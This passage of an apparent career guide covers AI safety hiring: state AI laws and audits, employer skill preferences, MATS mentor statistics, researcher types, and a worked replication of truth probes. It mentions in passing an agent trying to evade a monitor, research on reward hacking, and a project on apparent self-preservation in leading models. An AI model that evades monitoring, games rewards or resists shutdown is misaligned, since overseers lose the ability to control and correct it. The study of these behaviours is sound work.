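Legal definitions also affect experimental design. New York's law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This makes a control group with ordinary internet access particularly useful in studies of biological risks. If the control group had no sources at all, a study could find a large effect without showing that the model added anything the law covers.

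### What auditors need to know

Illinois goes further than the other states because it will require developers to pay for an annual check by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a move from companies' own reports to independent verification.

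An audit of compliance checks whether a company has kept the promises in its published safety framework, which is different from evaluating whether a model is safe. A vague promise, such as to "apply appropriate safeguards to highly capable models", gives an auditor almost nothing to check. If the company promises to keep unreleased weights on systems that only named employees can access, the auditor can compare the list of names with the access records. Auditors therefore need to know how companies store models and log access, and how to tell when a record is incomplete. People who write rules for audits need the same knowledge to decide which promises are specific enough to audit.

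Methods for external evaluation are still immature. The Commission expects that external evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods, and says it may develop a common approach. Until a common approach exists, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

### What employers find missing in candidates

In interviews in late 2025, MATS found that governance candidates mainly lacked policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what regulatory tools are available. Much of the other knowledge they need is tacit, such as when a proposal is politically viable and how to build relationships across party lines. MATS concluded that reading alone can't teach these things and that people need mentors and internships in government.

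Employers also said that social skills separated successful policy candidates from others with equally strong analytical ability. Successful candidates could build relationships with people who disagreed with them, accept partial wins and keep going through frustrating processes. For example, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill this year that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, but he plans to reintroduce it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia, an industry representative and a privacy advocate agreed at a December panel that AI needs more oversight, but disagreed about whether federal law should override state rules. A researcher who dismissed either of the other two panelists as an opponent of regulation would miss this shared view, from which a compromise could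 begin.

Clarke's interviews, which BlueDot republished, took place before any of these state laws. His interviewees worked at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. They also valued knowledge of institutions and the ability to manage relationships, but Clarke describes experience in or near an institution as very helpful, not strictly necessary. The difference from MATS may come from the choice of interviewees, since MATS included government bodies. It may also reflect the growing number of laws to implement. Both sets of interviews are too small to settle this.

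Clarke's interviewees thought that many junior researchers knew too few facts, including how AI systems are trained, how policymaking works in practice, how governments regulated earlier technologies and what the relevant law says. Some spent too much time learning which organisation was working on what, knowledge that is easy to pick up and counts for little in hiring. Others were held back by their writing, which people can improve more easily than their reasoning.

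Comments on the forum copy, *Some talent needs in AI governance*, identify two problems that the interviews did not cover. One commenter noted that policy knowledge depends heavily on the country, so someone highly qualified for this work in the UK may be badly underqualified in the US or India. Another, who had judged a competition for AI policy proposals, said the entrants' most common mistake was failing to consider whether the people subject to the rules could understand them, comply with them and prove that they had. These are individual opinions, but the second matches a practical problem for anyone designing audits.

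MATS recommends placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies, think tanks or industry bodies, and says this is far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation. GovAI, a research organisation, offers something similar in its three-month AI governance fellowship, the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. Fellows work on projects other than traditional research, some proposed by partner organisations, which in summer 2026 included AISI.

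### Questions that are not yet well posed

Clarke found a particular shortage of technical researchers who can answer questions that nobody has clearly defined. Governance organisations can hire a contractor to measure how fast a chip runs, but they can't easily hire one to answer Clarke's example, "how good will decentralised AI training get?", because working out what to ask is part of the job. Decentralised training spreads a training run over many small groups of computers, which matters to governance because regulators may be watching only large groups.

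A researcher might ask whether a developer could train a model with 10²⁵ operations without using any site large enough to attract attention. Training would take about 5.6 million GPU-hours on H100s running at half of peak speed, or about 2,600 GPUs running for 90 days. A developer could spread them over 26 sites with 100 GPUs each. Slow connections between the sites would reduce the speed, and if they halved it, the developer would need 52 such sites to finish in the same time. A regulator who inspected only sites with more than 1,000 GPUs would miss them all.

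The original question has become several smaller ones. An engineer can measure how much the slow connections reduce speed, an economist can estimate whether anyone would pay for twice as many GPUs to avoid inspection, and a lawyer can say who counts as the developer if different companies own the sites. Someone with only technical skills might have spent months improving the speed estimate, although in this example even halving the speed would not change what the regulator sees. Clarke says this work takes both technical expertise and an aptitude for high-level strategy.

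### Backgrounds of recent fellows

GovAI sets no fixed requirements for its research fellowship. It expects the most promising candidates to have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience in policy, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) says the winter fellows came from "a variety of professional backgrounds and academic disciplines" and some worked on subjects entirely new to them. One of them, Calvin Duff, had built neural networks at a NASA research centre before spending a decade in the British Foreign Office. At GovAI he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI.

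Duff went on to a fellowship at IAPS, which publishes fuller biographies. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, at least 13 of whom have worked in government, a legislature, the armed forces or diplomacy. These include nine of the ten senior fellows, among them a former US Army official and a Marine Corps pilot, but only four of the 18 junior fellows. Eleven of the junior fellows have studied or worked in mathematics, computing, engineering or data science. Junior fellows therefore often have technical knowledge but lack the government experience that employers told MATS was missing.

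## How the mix of skills differs by research area and role

The virologist who designs a test of biological risk, the engineer who runs it and the official who acts on the result need very different knowledge. The table lists what employers and researchers ask for in five research areas. Its last column includes skills that employers teach on the job or do not require of newcomers.

| Research area | Essential | Useful | Rarely used, or not needed at the start |
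|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Coding a simple transformer, in Nanda's view | Rigorous mathematics, which Simplex wants alongside experiments | Subject expertise outside computing: ARENA asks entrants for Python and basic mathematics |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Subject expertise, such as the virology PhD or equivalent that AISI wants | Running trials with human participants, as Hong and colleagues did | Deep machine learning expertise, which the Alan Turing Institute does not require |
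| Oversight and control | Coding experiments quickly, to which Perez gives the most weight | Game theory and complexity theory, which AISI applies to debate | Reinforcement learning, which Perez treats as a last resort |
| Theory | Proving theorems, which Timaeus requires of its theorists | Experiments on neural networks, which ARC lists as helpful | Knowledge of the group's own theory, which ARC and Timaeus will teach |
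| Governance | Knowing how government works, according to Teichman's interviewees | Technical research skill, which Clarke's interviewees found scarce | Mathematics, which MIRI's governance fellowship does not require |

The table leaves out writing and knowledge of threat models because people in every area need them. Each entry is based on one or two jobs or guides, so exceptions are easy to find. For example, AISI's role on specialised biological models requires hands-on machine learning as well as biology, and someone studying how reinforcement learning leads to reward hacking will use reinforcement learning.

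### Mentors' preferences at MATS

MATS's data from summer 2026 offers a partial test, because mentors in different areas chose from overlapping pools of applicants. A language model had given applicants five scores, and MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how well these predicted whether at least one stream in a research area would rank an applicant:

| | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
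|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants ranked | 41 of 604 | 60 of 699 | 59 of 627 |
| Research skill | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |
| AUC of the five scores together | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds of being ranked change when that score rises by a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) and the other four stay the same. For interpretability mentors, the factor for mathematics is e^1.16 ≈ 3.2, which would lift an applicant's chance of being ranked from 10% to 26%. For control and oversight mentors, the same rise in mathematics would lift it from 10% to only 11%.

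MATS publishes no confidence intervals, but a rough standard error for each coefficient is

1/√(np(1 − p)),

where n is the number of applicants in the calculation and p is the share whom mentors ranked. For control and oversight, n is 325, because many applicants lacked one of the five scores. If all 59 ranked applicants had complete scores, the standard error is about 0.14. If only 30 did, it is about 0.19. The 95% intervals in all three areas therefore extend roughly 0.3 to 0.4 either way, and further if the scores overlap in what they measure.

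By this standard, interpretability mentors clearly favor mathematics and research skill, and control and oversight mentors probably favor software engineering and soft skills. Most of the other coefficients could be zero. According to MATS's written summary, control mentors weight mathematics strongly negatively, but the estimate in MATS's table is +0.15.

The negative weight on soft skills in capability evaluations is harder to judge. It is just large enough to stand out, but MATS warns that large negative coefficients often arise when scores overlap. If people with good soft skills also tend to have good research scores, the calculation may give one score too much weight and offset the excess with a negative weight on the other. The result doesn't show that evaluators should communicate badly, and AISI wants its virologists to explain uncertainty to officials.

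The low AUC for capability evaluations fits the view that evaluators need subject expertise, since none of the five scores directly measures knowledge of viruses or network attacks. But MATS also put streams on biological risk, security and adversarial robustness in this group. Their mentors may have clear but different preferences, and combining them could produce a low AUC.

The interpretability figures suggest that the first table understates the value of mathematics, which makes up only 7% of the general score that MATS used to screen these applicants. Mentors may value it because their projects use it or because they see it as a sign of ability, and their rankings don't show which. The analysis also leaves out Nanda, who selects his fellows separately.

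Data on single streams is much weaker. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the general score with how each of 25 streams ranked its applicants. The correlation was −0.52 for ARC, 0 for the stream run by Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, and +0.15 for Abram Demski's stream. These figures are weak evidence that theorists look for something the general score misses, though the idea is plausible because MATS designed the score for experimental work. ARC ranked only six people, and with six people a correlation at least that far from zero occurs by chance about a third of the time. Only one of the 25 correlations, +0.88 for Roger Grosse's eight applicants, passes the usual 5% threshold, and about one in 25 would pass by chance.

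### Skills that employers advertise

Mentors choose trainees, whereas job advertisements show which skills organizations want to pay for. The 3,654 postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026 carry tags for their main skills. Research appears in 43%, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21% and information security in 19%. The mix depends heavily on the employer:

| Employer | Postings | Most common tags | Share of research postings also tagged software engineering |
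|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% | 46% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% | 32% |
| Non-governmental organizations | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% | 21% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% | 12% |

Research jobs at AI companies are about four times as likely as those at universities to have software engineering among their main requirements. AISI accounts for 215 of the 386 postings from public institutions and raises their average, because it tagged software engineering in 38% of its research postings, compared with 22% at the other public institutions.

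The postings cannot test the first table directly, because their tags do not distinguish interpretability from evaluations and none covers mathematics or deep learning. The postings also include security and product jobs throughout Google, so the high figure for information security does not mean that half of alignment researchers at companies need it. Only 8% of company postings combined information security with research. Employers also fill many jobs privately, without listing them on the board.

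Fellowship projects are evidence of what mentors think is worth working on. Of the 34 experimental streams in the MATS analysis, 13 worked on control and oversight, 11 on capability evaluations, eight on interpretability, two on security and one on something else, with one stream counted in two areas. Interpretability drew almost as many applicants as control and oversight, although it had five fewer streams and its streams ranked 18 fewer people. An applicant with no strong preference between the two would have faced less competition in control and oversight.

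*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) describes each fellowship project as "more like a bet than a menu". It labels projects from the public lists of four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) by theme to see where senior researchers are placing those bets. A theme's popularity therefore reflects mentors' forecasts, which may not match the jobs on offer when the fellows finish. Security may be an example, as it accounts for two of the 34 streams but almost half of company postings. MATS's autumn 2026 programme has a separate track for systems security.

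Research themes within one company can also call for different skills. According to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, mentors from OpenAI offer fellows projects in scalable oversight, control, interpretability, adversarial robustness and security, and on narrower topics such as reward hacking and infrastructure for safety evaluations. Someone building that infrastructure needs a control researcher's software skills more than the mathematics that interpretability mentors favour.

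### Research and implementation at AI companies

At the largest AI companies, Teichman found two separate tracks for technical safety work. Researchers explore and test new ideas, and implementers turn those ideas into production systems. In production, a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

In the earlier sycophancy example, researchers could publish their seven-point improvement with a fair control and an honest statement of its limits. An implementer also has to check whether the model now argues with users who are right, whether it still writes good code, and whether the method works with the company's other training.

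If the implementer runs 20 such tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Stopping at every alarm would block most harmless changes, but ignoring alarms would eventually let a harmful one through. So the implementer has to know which tests matter, repeat the doubtful ones, and negotiate with the teams responsible for the other qualities.

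Teichman says that this work requires senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop, and that nobody can study it outside the companies. The companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for these roles. External fellows have a better chance in safety research, particularly if they have expertise in an area such as evaluating language models.

Public fellowships mostly prepare people for the research track. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and public APIs and aim for publishable results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI's fellows receive API credits but no access to internal systems, and must produce something like a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI selects for research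 ability, technical judgement and execution, and accepts people from social science and human-computer interaction as well as computer science. Anthropic also has tracks in reinforcement learning and machine learning systems, which suit people who can train and debug large models across many machines, but even these fellows would probably see little of the competing demands on a commercial product.

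The division may have grown sharper since 2024, when yams and colleagues reported that virtually all roles at the large companies, including research, had a very high bar for software development. They warned that many developers would "risk drowning" in a codebase of that size. Teichman's interviewees still wanted people who could navigate large codebases and write code suited to how long it has to last. A script for one plot can be rough, but a tool that ten colleagues will use for a year needs tests and documentation. Testing and documenting everything would leave time for too few experiments, while shared tools written carelessly will break.

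### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

Two people in the same research area can also do different kinds of work. In 2024, yams and colleagues introduced the labels Iterator, Connector and Amplifier to describe this difference. The labels are rough, because experienced researchers tend to acquire the strengths of all three.

Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from each result and choose the next one. Perez is the main example. Experienced Iterators predict how an experiment will turn out and know what they will run as soon as a computer becomes free. Connectors link theory with experiments and create new agendas, as Paul Christiano did at ARC. Most can also design and run experiments, but they choose them based on their own theories. Amplifiers understand research well enough to be useful researchers, but their main strengths are communication and managing people and projects.

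In a project on monitoring AI agents, for example, a Connector might argue that a monitor should still work if the agent tries to evade it, and turn that idea into a game between two models. An Iterator would test 40 versions of the monitor in a month and notice that most failures involve long transcripts. An Amplifier might find that another team has already built a tool for long transcripts and persuade both teams to share it.

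The 2024 interviews found that organizations wanted different types:

| Organization | Priority in 2024 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators over Amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators over machine learning engineers | One Connector had usually founded the organization to pursue their own agenda |
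| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers over Iterators | A growing need for management |
| Independent researchers, in the view of funders | Iterators over Connectors | A preference for a few promising directions over many speculative ones |

Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, but they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organizations did. Academic AI research covers many approaches besides transformers, so universities have more use for people who can relate current models to older ideas.

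Demand for more Connectors was low almost everywhere. When asked whether their organization could use another person with big ideas, one interviewee said there were "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". Growing organizations looking for managers also reported that people with strong research vision tended to be less willing to compromise. They chose people who cooperated well, because their existing leaders could supply the vision.

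The types take different lengths of time to develop. A technically strong person with a problem to solve and a supportive community can become a useful Iterator fairly quickly, although someone from another field may need six months or more of training. Amplifiers learn most of their skills in ordinary jobs. Connectors improve by arguing about alignment with many different experts, which takes years and produces little visible output in the meantime. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written by someone at MATS, says the ideal programme for Connectors would last 12 to 24 months and that MATS's ten weeks are far from ideal.

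In late 2025, Teichman's interviewees still strongly preferred Iterators for current openings, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. MATS commented under the report that companies now want something closer to a combination of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing, particularly for people who can turn technical ideas into action in government. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, reports that organizations are growing, which fits the earlier finding that larger organizations have a greater need for Amplifiers.

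Job postings support the case for Amplifiers. Of 349 postings for leadership roles, 52% had a management tag and only 9% had a research tag. However, leadership roles were identifiable only by titles such as "Director" or "Head", so the sample includes many jobs far from research and probably misses some research team leaders.

Job postings are a much poorer guide to Connectors. According to *Why I funded PIBBSS*, the few who succeed usually build organizations, teams or grant programmes, so they create their own jobs rather than answer advertisements. Employers' low demand for Connectors is therefore compatible with Teichman's view that producing people who set agendas may help the field more than adding staff to existing agendas. The path is risky for an individual, though, because it takes years and a Connector whose ideas turn out to be mediocre has few employers to fall back on.

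### Generalists and specialists

In career advice for this field, "generalist" often means someone who works in operations or management. Researchers face a separate choice between knowing one area deeply and knowing several moderately well.

One argument for depth is that some problems cannot be divided among people with moderate knowledge. Five researchers who have each read a virology textbook may all miss that a model's laboratory advice fails at the hardest step. The same applies to the proofs behind singular learning theory, where one mistaken assumption can invalidate the result.

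Comparative advantage is another argument for depth. Suppose an interpretability specialist needs two weeks for an interpretability study and three weeks for an evaluation, while a colleague needs 12 weeks for a study and four for an evaluation. If the team needs four studies and three evaluations, the specialist can do all the studies in eight weeks while the colleague does the evaluations in 12. If they swapped, the colleague would need 48 weeks for the studies. The specialist should therefore concentrate on interpretability, and the colleague is still useful despite being slower at both tasks.

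Google DeepMind's interpretability team has used this principle to choose its problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But the same paper is also evidence for breadth, because it describes how the team moved within a year from an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer networks to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, with experiments to measure progress. A newcomer who had spent that year preparing only for reverse engineering would have had to adapt.

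How long an agenda lasts therefore affects how much preparation is worthwhile. If a year of specialised study produces no research but makes someone 25% more productive afterwards, it takes four more years to make up for the lost one. If the agenda lasts only two years after the study, the study has to make the person 50% more productive. Skills that carry over to the next agenda, such as linear algebra, debugging or statistics, do not have this problem. The DeepMind team's emphasis on comparative advantage suggests that deep knowledge can carry over too, if the specialist is willing to apply it to different questions.

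Kidd argues against abandoning slow research agendas. If AI systems eventually do research quickly and in parallel, a plan that would have taken people decades might take much less time, but someone needs to have done the early work. He compares MATS to an index fund that holds many kinds of project. This breadth makes sense for a programme, which can support 100 specialists in different subjects, but an individual who divided a year among 100 subjects would learn very little about any of them.

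Small teams have more reason to want breadth. An organization of six people may need one person to design an evaluation, write the code, analyse the results and explain them to a funder. In 2024, organizations of this size preferred Iterators to machine learning engineers, which suggests that they valued people who could run an experiment from start to finish. Teichman also recommends that researchers learn something about forecasting, the economics of computing power and the assumptions behind different agendas. A specialist without this knowledge may keep working on a problem after it has stopped mattering.

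MATS's coefficients allow a rough comparison of the two profiles. Take an all-round applicant who is one standard deviation above average on all five scores, and a specialist who is two standard deviations above average on the score that mentors in the area weight most and average on the rest. Compared with an average applicant, their odds of being ranked change by these factors:

| | All-round applicant | Specialist |
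|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 12 | 10 (mathematics) |
| Control and oversight | 4.9 | 2.7 (software engineering) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 1.0 | 1.9 (machine learning engineering) |

The all-round applicant's lead over the specialist is largest in control and oversight, while in interpretability the two do about equally well. For evaluation mentors, being better than average at everything makes no difference, although the coefficients there are uncertain enough that the order of the two profiles could be reversed. The calculation assumes that strengths add up, so it cannot show whether a rare combination is worth more than the sum of its parts. It also measures mentors' choices, not what applicants achieved afterwards.

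Employers mostly report shortages of people with particular combinations of skills. Teichman's interviewees had particular difficulty finding senior researchers who can both set an agenda and supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people, so organizations tend to hire people who need little help, even when there is money for more staff. Growing organizations in 2024 had trouble finding people with both research vision and the ability to compromise, and governance employers lacked people who understood both the technology and government. Research and policy were the most common pair of tags in the job postings, appearing together in 414 of them, though that shows demand for the combination and not how hard it is to find.

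These combinations do not require equal depth in every skill. A virologist who can question an evaluation's design, for example, has deep knowledge of one subject and knows enough about AI to work with colleagues. This profile suits subjects that take years to learn and teams large enough to supply the other skills. Broader preparation suits people who have not chosen an area or who want to join a small organization, where no one else may have the skills they lack.

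## What newcomers lack and how replication and independent projects help

Few newcomers start with the individual skills, let alone the combinations that employers struggle to find. Accounts of what they lack differ because employers see the applicants they turn down, fellows see the gaps in their own CVs, and mentors see how someone works from week to week.

### Employers

In late 2025, MATS concluded from interviews with employers that research taste is perhaps the most essential missing skill and the hardest to teach. It includes choosing a promising direction, keeping a project to a sensible size and deciding what to do next without constant guidance. Employers said a three-month fellowship is often too short to show who can do this and who works well only under close supervision.

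They also missed two engineering skills, writing code suited to how long it needs to last and navigating a large codebase. These are hard to practise alone. In a shared codebase, a change that speeds up one experiment may silently alter the data for every other experiment that uses the same function, and someone who has only written their own scripts has never had to check for this. Nanda writes in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team at Google DeepMind rejects otherwise promising researchers.

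The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed also lacked people for work outside research. According to Barnes, they had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know something about AI risk.

### Fellows

Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) asked the 60 fellows in MATS's summer 2023 programme what obstacles they faced to a successful alignment career. At the end of the programme, 75% named their publication record, the most common answer. Publication record and software engineering experience were the only obstacles that more fellows named at the end than at the start. Since the fellows had probably not become worse at either, they may have learned how much each mattered, or solved other problems first.

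According to MATS, publication record was again the most common obstacle in the next programme, in winter 2023–24, when over 60% of fellows named it at the end. This time the number who named it fell during the programme. MATS thinks these fellows aimed more deliberately at a publishable project, while the earlier ones had repeatedly changed direction or done unpublishable work.

Mentors tended to rate the fellows' technical skills and knowledge of the field higher than the fellows did themselves. They thought that 43 of the 56 fellows they evaluated could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, but only 23 could get an offer from an AI company's safety team. So many fellows needed only more time to publish, but a paper alone would not have been enough to get them a company job. These surveys are more than two years old, and standards have risen since.

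### Mentors

Perez's advice in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* is mostly about avoiding slow iteration. His ideal collaborator discusses an idea one day, reports the next day whether it worked, and has so many results that a weekly hour with the supervisor feels too short. He advises limiting runs to about 16 hours, which makes a large difference over time. A researcher who starts a 16-hour run every evening gets five results a week. A 30-hour run started at 6 p.m. on Monday ends at midnight on Tuesday, so the researcher reads the result on Wednesday morning and gets only one every two days. Over a ten-week fellowship, that is about 25 results to learn from instead of 50.

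Newcomers also often commit to an idea too early. Nanda says that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to recognise bad ones. He advises trying another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously considering another project after two days. He also recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks and abandoning the project after each one unless it is going very well. But people who change projects too readily never learn how to get unstuck. Frequent changes can also reduce the number of papers people publish, which may have happened to MATS's summer 2023 fellows.

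Mentors also find that newcomers are not skeptical enough of their own results. *My most common advice for junior researchers* sorts most of its author's feedback into doing quick sanity checks, saying precisely what one means, and "asking why one more time". A later post, *Common advice 3 asking why one more time*, explains that the author used to call the last of these "being skeptical", but found that the phrase did not tell people what to do. The author warns that people can take each piece of advice too far.

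Nanda is skeptical because most true results are unexciting, while many false ones are exciting. Suppose that 10 of 100 exciting hypotheses are true. Experiments confirm 8 of the 10, but bugs, luck and poor controls also produce positive results for 18 of the 90 false ones. Only 8 of the 26 positive results (31%) are then real. If the researchers rewrite the code from scratch, and 90% of the real results but only 20% of the false ones survive, about 7 real and 4 false results remain, so about two-thirds are real.

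### Experienced professionals

Some experienced people who try to enter AI safety from other careers say that poor communication holds them back more than a lack of skill. They do not know what evidence of their ability employers in the field would recognise, and they receive little explanation when they fail. One person with a decade of experience in product management was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what kind of project would count. Several people told someone with over 20 years in public health that former government employees are too rigid for this work.

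That seems at odds with the shortage of government experience that employers described to MATS. Employers may want people who have government experience and also know about AI, and may find it hard to judge someone who has only the experience. Replicating a machine learning paper would do little to help a person in this position. A short analysis of how their former agency would enforce an AI law might help more, since it would show both their experience and their knowledge of AI.

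### Replicating a paper in 30 hours

Replication means redoing a published experiment to see whether it gives the same result. It suits beginners because someone else has already chosen the question and published an answer to compare with. Nanda recommends several ways to start, including replicating a paper's main result and then extending it. He suggests spending two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.

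One of his suggestions is to repeat the linear probes for truth from *The Geometry of Truth* on a newer model. The paper's main claim is that large language models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a direction in those activations. A newcomer might plan the project like this:

| Step | Hours | What it practises |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a paper and one claim | 3 | Keeping a project small |
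| Predict the result | 1 | Noticing when an intuition is wrong |
| Rebuild the smallest version | 8 | Fast implementation |
| Compare with the paper | 3 | Judging whether a difference is real |
| Find the cause of a discrepancy | 8 | Debugging and skepticism |
| Extend the result | 7 | Choosing the next experiment |

The total of 30 hours is a little under four working days, or three weeks for someone with ten hours a week to spare. An open model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB of GPU memory, and 1,000 statements of 15 tokens each take it less than a minute to process. If the model has 32 layers with activations of 4,096 numbers, storing the last token's activations from every layer takes

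1,000 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 262 MB,

so the newcomer can run the model once and do the rest on a laptop. Ten hours of rented GPU time would leave plenty of room for mistakes, and would cost $20 at $2 an hour.

Nanda advises beginners choosing a paper to avoid methods that are highly technical or need a lot of computing power. Testing an old method on a new model is easier than testing it on a new concept, because the data already exist.

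In Nanda's exercise for developing research taste, the newcomer reads only a paper's introduction and then predicts the method and results. For example, the newcomer might predict that a probe will be right about 95% of the time on new statements about cities and 85% of the time on translations of Spanish words. The exercise gives feedback in an hour, while the newcomer's own project may take months to do so.

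The smallest version uses one model, one layer and one set of statements, such as "The city of Lyon is in France" and "The city of Lyon is in Peru". The newcomer trains on 800 statements and keeps 200 for testing, with no city in both sets. If μ₁ is the average activation for true training statements and μ₀ the average for false ones, the probe's direction is

θ = μ₁ − μ₀,

and the probe classifies a new activation x as true if θ · (x − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2) is above zero. This takes a few lines of code and has no settings to tune.

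Suppose the probe scores 61%. The paper could be wrong about newer models, but a beginner's bug is much more likely, so the newcomer tests the possible causes one at a time:

| Possible cause | Quick check | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are out of step with the statements | Print 20 statements with their labels | "Lyon is in Peru" has the label "true" |
| The script reads filler tokens | Run the statements one at a time | Accuracy jumps |
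| The chosen layer is too early or too late | Repeat the test at every layer | Accuracy is high at another layer |
| The model does not know the facts | Ask it which countries 20 of the cities are in | Wrong answers |
| The newer model works differently | Run the same script on a model from the paper | The script succeeds only on the older model |

Reiter (2025), in *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, recommends reading samples of the data, the model's output and the evaluation's output before anything else. He says an hour or two of this catches many problems and can save weeks of work on a faulty experiment.

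In this case, running the statements one at a time raises the accuracy to 96%. When a model processes several sentences together, the software pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. Here it put them at the end, so for the shorter statements the script had been reading filler instead of the last word. A newcomer with no published figure to compare against might have concluded that the model barely represents truth.

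The paper's figure may still differ slightly. With 200 test statements, the 95% interval around 96% runs from about 93% to 99%, so the gap between 96% and a published figure of 98% could come from sampling error alone. Investigating a two-point gap would waste the hours set aside for the extension.

### Extending the result

A newcomer can extend the project by asking once more why the probe works. It may detect truth, or only that a city and a country go together. Adding "not" to the statements distinguishes these explanations, because "The city of Lyon is not in France" is false even though Lyon and France match.

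Suppose the probe scores 6% on the negated statements. A probe that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%, so this one is reliably detecting the wrong thing. A simple model shows how that could happen. Let m be +1 if the city is in the named country and −1 if it isn't, and let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Suppose that, after subtracting the average for each type of sentence, an activation is

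x = m**a** + t**b**,

where **a** is the direction for matching and **b** the direction for truth. In the original statements m always equals t, so the probe's direction is θ = 2(**a** + **b**). A true negated statement has m = −1 and t = +1, which gives x = **b** − **a** and a score of

θ · x = 2(**a** + **b**) · (**b** − **a**) = 2(|**b**|² − |**a**|²).

The probe gets these statements wrong whenever the matching direction is longer than the truth direction.

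The same algebra suggests training on equal numbers of original and negated statements. Half of the true ones then have m = +1 and half have m = −1, so the matching direction averages out and leaves θ = 2**b**. If the new probe scores well on both kinds of statement about cities it was not trained on, the model probably has a separate direction for truth. If it scores about 50%, this layer may have no such direction, and the newcomer has found a limit to the claim. The newcomer could also extend the project to role-play, where earlier lie detectors failed.

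### Replications that found errors

The errors a replication can uncover depend on how much of the original it reuses. Running the original code on the original data mainly shows that the code produces the published number. Writing new code can uncover a programming error, and collecting new data can uncover a flaw in the old data. Collecting new data matters more than beginners may expect because, according to Reiter, errors in all but the best-known datasets usually go unreported and uncorrected.

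Nanda describes how later researchers overturned the explanation for RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. RMU's developers believed that it relied on a meaningful direction in the activations. Follow-up work found that it worked by adding a vector so large that it broke the model, and that a random vector did just as well. The developers could have found this by replacing their vector with a random one. Nanda recommends this kind of check, called an ablation, for every part of a complicated method.

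Another project, which he supervised, examined apparent self-preservation in leading models and found that the assumed motive did not explain the behaviour. The team started with simple methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and never needed more complicated ones.

Researchers sometimes replicate each other by accident. Perez tells junior colleagues not to despair if someone publishes their idea first, because they can compare the two sets of results. Agreement makes both more credible, and a difference may be informative, for example if one team studied base models and the other models trained on human feedback. Nobody in these accounts counted how many replications failed, so the accounts show what a replication can catch but not how often published results are wrong.

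### What replication does not teach

Replicating a paper gives practice in judging results but not in choosing questions, because the original researchers already chose them. Nanda thinks beginners should accept this, ignoring research taste at first and borrowing ideas from papers or mentors. He argues that it takes months to learn whether an idea is good, while debugging gives feedback within hours.

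Later, a newcomer can practise research taste on independent projects. Nanda suggests spending an hour writing down at least 20 ideas, rating each out of 10, and comparing the ratings with a mentor's. The reasons for every large disagreement are worth discussing. Before a meeting, the newcomer can also write down what they expect the mentor to say. Both exercises let the newcomer learn from a mentor's judgement instead of waiting months for results, so they teach the newcomer to imitate that mentor, including any mistakes.

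Over the ten weeks of MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, fellows' ratings of their own research taste rose by an average of 1.35 points out of 10, compared with 1.53 for technical skill and 1.93 for knowledge of the field. The differences are small and the ratings subjective, but they fit the view that taste develops more slowly than technical skill or knowledge.

Replication also gives little experience with large codebases. A probe, for example, takes perhaps 200 lines of code that nobody else will ever change. Nanda says he has no great advice on deeper engineering skills beyond working in larger codebases and programming alongside more experienced people. The employers MATS interviewed suggested giving fellows access to shared computing clusters and large codebases, where they would submit changes for others to review. Someone outside a fellowship could get part of this experience by fixing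 bugs in an open-source research tool.

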